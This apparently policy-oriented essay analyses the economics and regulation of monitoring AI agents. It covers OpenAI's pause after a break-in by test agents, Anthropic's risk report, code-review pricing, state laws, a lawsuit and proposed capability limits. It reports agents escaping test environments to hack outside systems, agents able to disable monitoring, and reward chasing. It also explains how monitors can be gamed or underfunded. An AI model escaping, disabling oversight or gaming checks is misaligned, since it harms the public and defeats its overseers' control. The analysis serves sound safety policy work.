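Anthropic also gave up some competitive advantage for safety in this period. Chief executive Dario Amodei lists several examples in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei says the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also accepts many false alarms from its biology filters, although competitors sometimes advertise that their own models are more permissive.

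Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The delay and the filters mainly protected against customers who might misuse a model, so they are only indirect evidence about checks on agents. The biology filters do show how a false alarm can lose a developer customers under competition, since a frustrated biologist can switch to a rival the same day.

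### What OpenAI gave up in August 2026

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Outside testers also found gaps in the monitoring it had at the time.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its best models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let some of this work resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

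OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It also began monitoring all other tool use by Astra, a model it had not yet released. The Next Web reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI would not pass the 20% overhead on to customers. Internal research had no particular customer to bill, however, and OpenAI still had to pay for the compute or take it from other work.

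The restrictions only slightly reduced OpenAI's overall computing, despite the word "pause." The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes internal figures for the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips counted and that total use fell by about 2%.

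Moving the chips had a cost even though they were not idle, because OpenAI presumably gave up work it valued more for work it valued less. If an hour on Astra was worth $10 to the company and an hour on another model $8, each hour moved cost it $2. The direct effect on sales also seems to have been limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it moved the model, and Altman said the pause would mainly affect later releases.

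OpenAI had another reason for the change besides the accident. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Fortune reports that the company's framework committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

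This is the best evidence in the record that a voluntary commitment can affect spending. OpenAI had promised to act at a certain level of danger, and it acted when it could no longer rule out that level. However, the company judged for itself whether Astra had reached that level, and it was already rewriting the framework.

### Anthropic's case for carrying on

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 186-page document published four days before OpenAI's announcement, argued that the company did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. But it raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers.

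Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, suggested several explanations for the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, or its models might be less capable and so not yet show the same problems. It might also have seen warning signs that it had not discussed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that the risk is low partly on the models' limited ability to act covertly, partly on evidence that they have no severe hidden misalignment, and partly on monitoring and other safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing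 from the public version of the report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If they are right, Anthropic could carry on safely in August without especially good monitoring. Models' limited capability protects a developer at no cost, but that protection disappears as models improve. Anthropic would then have to strengthen its checks before a more dangerous model arrived, possibly without an accident to show that the old checks were inadequate.

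It is hard to judge when that moment has come. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer that waits for a threshold before buying more protection will buy it too late if its measurements lag behind its models' capabilities.

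Anthropic spent more on checking after its own incidents. The first search through its cybersecurity evaluations missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, in which a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude. If those averaged 10,000 tokens, reading them once at the public price of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $740,000.

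Anthropic later stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access, at least temporarily. It added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

By September leaders of both companies were calling for slower progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. But Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei made his appeal partway through METR's assessment, so the estimate is weak evidence about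 whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards, but it fits the earlier models of a race.

### Why the budgets rose when they did

OpenAI announced its wider monitoring about a month after the break-in. The company could hardly have invented all the necessary technology in that time, so it could probably have monitored more of this work earlier. That supports one claim in the third position, that a developer can have a workable checker and still leave large areas uncovered.

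It is less clear that competition was the reason. OpenAI spent more in August than in June, although its rivals were just as strong. The simplest explanation is that it had underestimated the danger of the work it left unmonitored. In the earlier budget model, a firm that underestimates the harm its agents could do spends too little even if it has no competitors. With k at 20, a firm that raised its estimate tenfold would add about 12 percentage points of overhead.

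An accident can also change how much harm a firm expects to suffer from the next one. After July, OpenAI could expect regulators, customers and its own staff to react more strongly to a second break-in. Its estimate of the danger and the share of the harm it would bear may both have risen, and there is not enough public information to separate the two.

If OpenAI had simply misjudged the danger, the lesson may last, and other developers can learn it without an accident of their own. If it was mainly responding to outside pressure, its spending could fall as attention fades. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said that how long OpenAI's effort lasts and how strong it is would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI was still widening its coverage in November, but four months is a short time for judging whether the effort will last.

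The stock market could add to the pressure. Heath thought that if OpenAI had already been public, its August decision might well have caused a strong market reaction. Investors might see spending a fifth more compute on monitored work as waste, or as cheap protection against a lawsuit or a forced shutdown.

No developer publishes its total spending on monitoring, so outsiders can't follow these changes directly. OpenAI's 20% overhead applies only to the work it monitors, and the company has not said what share of its compute that is. Checking would add 2% to its total inference compute if it monitored a tenth of that compute, and 10% if it monitored half. A developer could lower its average overhead ratio by extending a check that uses little compute to more work, although its total spending would rise. To compare developers, outsiders would need to know each one's total checking compute,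 total agent compute and how much of the agents' activity the checks covered.

### What customers pay for code review

Customers have been more willing to pay for checks that improve what they buy, and the clearest example is the review of AI-written code. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports that code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled in a year and that reviewing the code had become a bottleneck.

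By October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive. They attribute its adoption partly to a low "safety tax", meaning it took little of programmers' time and attention.

Anthropic launched a competing product, Code Review, in March 2026. Several agents examine a change at once, each looking for a different kind of problem, and another step then tests their findings to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. At the public price of Claude Fable 5.2, $20 would pay for about 1.5 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, far more than one pass through a typical change would use.

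Whether that is expensive depends on how much the change cost to write. Few companies publish such figures, but The Next Web reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. The table compares a $20 review with three possible costs of writing the change. The last column assumes the customer opts for a new review after each of five revisions.

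| Cost of the agent's work on one change | One review, relative to that cost | Five reviews, relative to that cost |
|---|---|---|
| $3.44, as in the earlier 100-step run | 5.8 | 29 |
| $60, if $600 pays for ten changes | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| $600, if it pays for one change | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Researchers at OpenAI use much more AI than most programmers, and not all of that $600 is spent on writing code. For many ordinary customers, a review probably costs more than the agent's work on a small change. They may buy it anyway, because the alternative is paying a person to do the review, and at $150 an hour, $20 pays for eight minutes of a programmer's time.

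Some evidence suggests that the reviews are useful. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool on its own code, according to AI World. OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer imply that about one in six reviews of its coding agent's work leads to a correction. At that rate, $20 reviews would cost about $120 per correction, which is a good price if the bug would have cost $400 to repair later.

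Competition also affects how much compute goes into each review. AI World describes a team of 100 programmers who each submit one change per working day. At $20 a review, the team would pay about $40,000 a month, or $400 per programmer. CodeAnt AI, a rival, advertises unlimited reviews for $24 per user a month. That is $1.20 per review for the same team, so the company would lose money if it spent close to $20 of compute on each. Its reviews might be good enough for most customers, but a buyer who can't measure what share of bugs each product finds has a reason to choose the lower price.

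Anthropic also lets an organisation cap its monthly spending on reviews, after which the system skips further reviews and posts a notice. If the team in the example set a cap of $20,000, it would reach it about halfway through the month. Reviews never block a change on their own, although customers can build a system that uses the findings to do so. These features are sensible for a tool that finds ordinary bugs, but they would make it a weak defence against sabotage, because an agent's most dangerous change could arrive after the money had run out.

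### Why bug-finding may not pay for checks on misconduct

By default, Anthropic's reviewer looks for bugs that would break a working product. Some misconduct, such as a deliberate security flaw, would show up in the same search. But a reviewer that reads only the code can't see what else the agent did.

A customer's incentives also differ between the two problems. The team of 100 programmers submits about 24,000 changes a year, and reviewing each change once would cost $480,000 in total. If one review in six leads to a correction worth $400, the team saves $1.6 million, more than three times the cost of the reviews.

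Now suppose that one change in 100,000 involves serious misconduct that does $10 million of harm, of which the team's company bears $200,000. The company would face such a case about once every four years. On average, misconduct would cost the company $48,000 a year and cost everyone together $2.4 million. A separate check of each change, at $5 per change, would cost $120,000 a year. Even a perfect checker would cost the company more than it saved, although it would prevent twenty times as much harm as it cost.

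The company would also have trouble telling whether such a checker worked. Programmers see within days whether a bug-finder's comments are useful, but a misconduct checker that raises no alarms for three years may be working perfectly on honest agents or missing all misconduct. Unless someone plants test cases, a vendor that quietly halves the compute behind each check may lose no customers.

Selling both checks together could solve part of this problem. The reviewer has already read the change and the code around it, so the extra work is mainly reading the agent's record. In the earlier example, a model the same size as the agent could read a 100,000-token record for $1.80. For 24,000 changes a year, that would cost about $43,000, slightly less than the $48,000 the company would expect to lose. At 80% recall, however, the check would prevent only about $38,000 of those losses, so it would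 not be worth buying for that saving alone.

A company that sells both the agent and the reviewer could include the extra check in the price of the review, which would add about 9% to a $20 bill. The company would often already have the agent's record, and one serious incident could hurt its sales to every customer. But the check would also add false alarms, and a rival that left it out could offer a cheaper product with fewer of them.

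## Whether laws, liability or agreements can keep monitoring budgets up

In the example of the 100-programmer team, a separate misconduct check on every code change would cost the company $120,000 a year but save it only $48,000, while saving everyone together $2.4 million. A government could require the check anyway. It could also make the company liable for more of the harm, or make it buy insurance, so that carelessness costs money before anything goes wrong. Developers could agree to do the same amount of checking, or share tools that make checking cheaper.

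### How each instrument changes a firm's choice

The earlier budget model gives a rough idea of how much each of these would help. The table starts with a firm that bears a tenth of the harm its agents do and loses sales when it checks them, which doubles the cost of checking. Without checks, its agents would do harm worth ten times their compute bill. The effectiveness of checking, k, is 20.

| Change | Overhead | Risk that remains |
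|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| All firms check equally, so the firm loses no sales | 15% | 5% |
| A law requires an overhead of at least 20% | 20% | 1.8% |
| The firm bears half the harm | 20% | 2% |
| Shared tools double k to 40 | 7% | 5% |
| Shared tools and a 20% minimum | 20% | 0.03% |

A minimum only helps if it is higher than what firms already do, so a 10% minimum would change nothing here. Better tools on their own lead the firm to spend less, but with a minimum in place the whole improvement goes into lower risk. (The last figure is unrealistically low because the model ignores blind spots that extra checking can't remove.)

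Insurance gives a firm a reason to keep checking if the insurer can see how much the firm checks and sets the premium accordingly. Suppose a firm has a compute bill of $1 million and must insure the half of the harm for which it is liable. Expected claims are about $450,000 a year at a checking overhead of 12%, and about $90,000 at 20%, so $80,000 of extra checking saves about $360,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't see how much the firm checks, the premium doesn't fall when the firm checks more, and an insured firm has less reason to check than an uninsured one. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there have been few for serious misconduct by agents. A fault in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

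Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, covering which model ran, which tools it used and what data it read. A checker built for one company's agents could then work on another's.

### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. But the law sets no minimum for monitoring coverage, recall or spending, so each developer decides how much monitoring to commit to.

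New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

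The Illinois audits compare what a developer does with what it promised, which gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promises to check 5% of its agents' activity and does so will pass, while one that promises 100% and manages 80% may fail, even if it catches far more. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, one of Anthropic's critics, says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

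The fines are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on its agents' compute, raising the monitoring overhead from 12% to 20% costs another $80 million a year, so such a fine would hardly affect its decision.

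Incident-reporting rules can give developers a reason to monitor less, because a company that monitors little will discover little and have less to report. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

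The break-in may not count as a "critical safety incident" under California law. It killed and injured nobody, so it would qualify only if it either caused more than $1 billion of damage or involved a model deceiving OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

The EU AI Act requires more in areas it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, the systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties apply to a bank that uses an agent as well as the company that built it, whereas the American state laws apply only to developers. But the Act doesn't specify what share of the logs anyone has to read, and most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

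### California's suit against OpenAI

Because no level of monitoring is required, a court may have to decide after an accident whether a developer did enough. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

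California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that the company's conduct was a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each incident were one violation, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack, the penalty for that attack would be $1.75 million. If it counted each user who saw a misleading safety claim, the penalty for a million users would be $2.5 billion.

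The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to tell which profits came from poorly monitored tests. A court order could affect monitoring more directly. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but a ruling that the attack was foreseeable would be a warning to every other developer that runs similar tests.

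Even people who want to limit developers' liability may accept it in a case like this. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, published more than a year before the break-in, argues that developers shouldn't have to pay for everything their customers do with a model. But it also says a company should be liable for the harm if its model escapes from internal tests and starts scamming people online.

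Amodei wants developers to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them. Under this rule, the level of care a court considers reasonable works much like a legal minimum. Suppose a court would consider a 20% checking overhead reasonable, and a firm with a $1 million compute bill has an overhead of 12%. Its agents would cause about $900,000 of expected harm. If victims could trace only a fifth of that to the firm, it would still expect to pay about $180,000. Raising its overhead to 20% would remove that liability and cost $160,000, including lost sales.

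Courts also don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

However, much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. Besides the 80 incidents, Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide it is safer to monitor less, or at least to keep fewer records. A legal duty to monitor and keep records would make it harder for them to do either.

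### An agreement among developers

The developers have begun to discuss common limits. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until monitoring had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that common standards would keep a careful company from losing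 ground to its rivals.

The proposal would change a developer's incentives more than a required budget would. Spending on monitoring normally slows a company down or raises its prices. If a company can't build its next model until it can monitor that model well, better monitoring helps it get ahead. But the Greek site InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

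Pachocki would set the limits partly by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

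Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that this number misses too much. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Reinforcement learning explains most of the difference, because it can make a model much more capable without improving its log-perplexity. Kaplan warns that a limit on log-perplexity alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. Pachocki had already acknowledged several of the measure's weaknesses and proposed using it alongside others.

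Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. Kaplan also thinks developers can keep track of specific kinds of misconduct, such as escapes from test environments, by making their monitoring models more capable in proportion to the models they watch. METR's comparison of agents' and checkers' time horizons also suggested this.

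### Whether competitors may agree to this

American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to slow development could fall into the first category, while courts would view joint safety research with independent timetables very differently.

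A shared minimum for monitoring is probably between the two. It wouldn't limit what developers build, but it would raise their costs and might delay releases. The argument for it also resembles one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as "deeply suspicious" of requests for exemptions. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information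 about threats such as loss of control. It would help developers warn each other, but agreeing on a minimum monitoring budget goes beyond sharing information.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a special exemption, and many would welcome guidance from the agencies. Developers could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned monitoring standard. One expert prefers that the government regulate AI developers in advance. A legal minimum would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

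### What a minimum should measure

The simplest rule would require developers to spend a fixed percentage of their agents' compute on checking. A regulator could verify compliance from computing records, but the rule would reward spending whether or not the checking caught anything. Anthropic cut its dangerous-content classifiers' share of compute from 23.7% to about 1%, which it would have had little reason to attempt under a 20% rule. A developer could also meet the target by having a weak checker read everything eight times, even though Dong found that eight readings caught less than three times as many faulty programs as one.

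Measures of compute can also go out of date. Kaplan says most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in SB 53. If Kaplan's figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, as the law's threshold does, most of those models aren't "frontier models" under California law. In June Anthropic proposed using a threshold of 10²⁵ for federal rules and switching later to measures of capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

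A rule about results would leave developers free to find cheaper methods. It might require checkers to catch 90% of serious misconduct with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Without the limit on false alarms, a checker could pass by flagging everything. The catch rate is hard to measure in a way that outsiders can trust, because nobody knows how much real misconduct a checker has missed.

A regulator could mix hidden test cases into the records that a checker reads. If the checker catches 29 out of 29 cases, the regulator can be 95% confident that its recall on cases like these is at least 90%. But a checker with 95% recall would pass this test only 23% of the time. With 200 cases and a pass mark of 188, a checker with 95% recall would pass about 80% of the time, and one with 90% recall would pass less than 5% of the time.

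The test cases could come from records of real incidents at several companies. No agent would then have to be made to misbehave for the test, and it would matter less if a model suspected it was being tested. The regulator would have to keep the cases secret and replace them often, or developers would train their checkers to recognise them. Even then, the result would be a poor guide to how well a checker catches new kinds of misconduct. A rule could therefore combine a recall test with a minimum level of coverage, so that some checker at least looks at all the riskiest work.

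### Moving abroad, and the burden on small firms

Rules in one place may drive activity elsewhere. The state laws limit this by applying to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. A company that still wants customers in California can't avoid the law by moving its office to another country, but a foreign developer that doesn't sell there can ignore it.

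Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That objection has less force against a monitoring rule, because developers could keep using most of their compute for the work itself. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer that checks all its agents can use 83% of it for their work if monitoring adds an overhead of 20%, or 99% if the overhead is 1%. OpenAI has proposed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown. It could also set a common minimum for monitoring, but it doesn't exist yet.

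Ferguson suspects that AI companies want rules as "barriers to entry" against smaller rivals. Compute for checking grows with the amount of agent activity, so it doesn't favour large firms much. Audits, lawyers and reports favour them more, because a bill of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a firm earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The state laws address this by sparing firms with revenue below $500 million their heaviest duties. But a small company can also run dangerous agents, so a monitoring duty might be better based on what the agents can do.

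### What a regulator could verify

Coverage is the easiest thing to verify. The regulator picks runs at random and asks for the checker's verdict on each, with the time it was recorded. If the checker examined all 299 runs in a random sample, the regulator can be 95% confident that it examined at least 99% of all runs. If 10% of runs went unreviewed, as may have happened with about that share of OpenAI's Codex traffic, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

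This works only if the list of runs is complete. The regulator could compare the list with records of chip use. If the listed runs account for only 80% of a cluster's computing, the developer would have to explain the rest. The same records would show how much compute went to checking, and the alert logs would show how long people took to respond.

Outsiders need access to do any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz says they haven't fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. After METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this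 makes METR's work harder to check. Figures for coverage, recall and response times should be easier to publish, because they reveal little about how to train a better model.

Illinois could give auditors some of the access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers will have to show auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of their published documents. If lawmakers also required each framework to state numerical targets for coverage and recall, auditors could test those figures, and developers that chose low targets would have to disclose them publicly.
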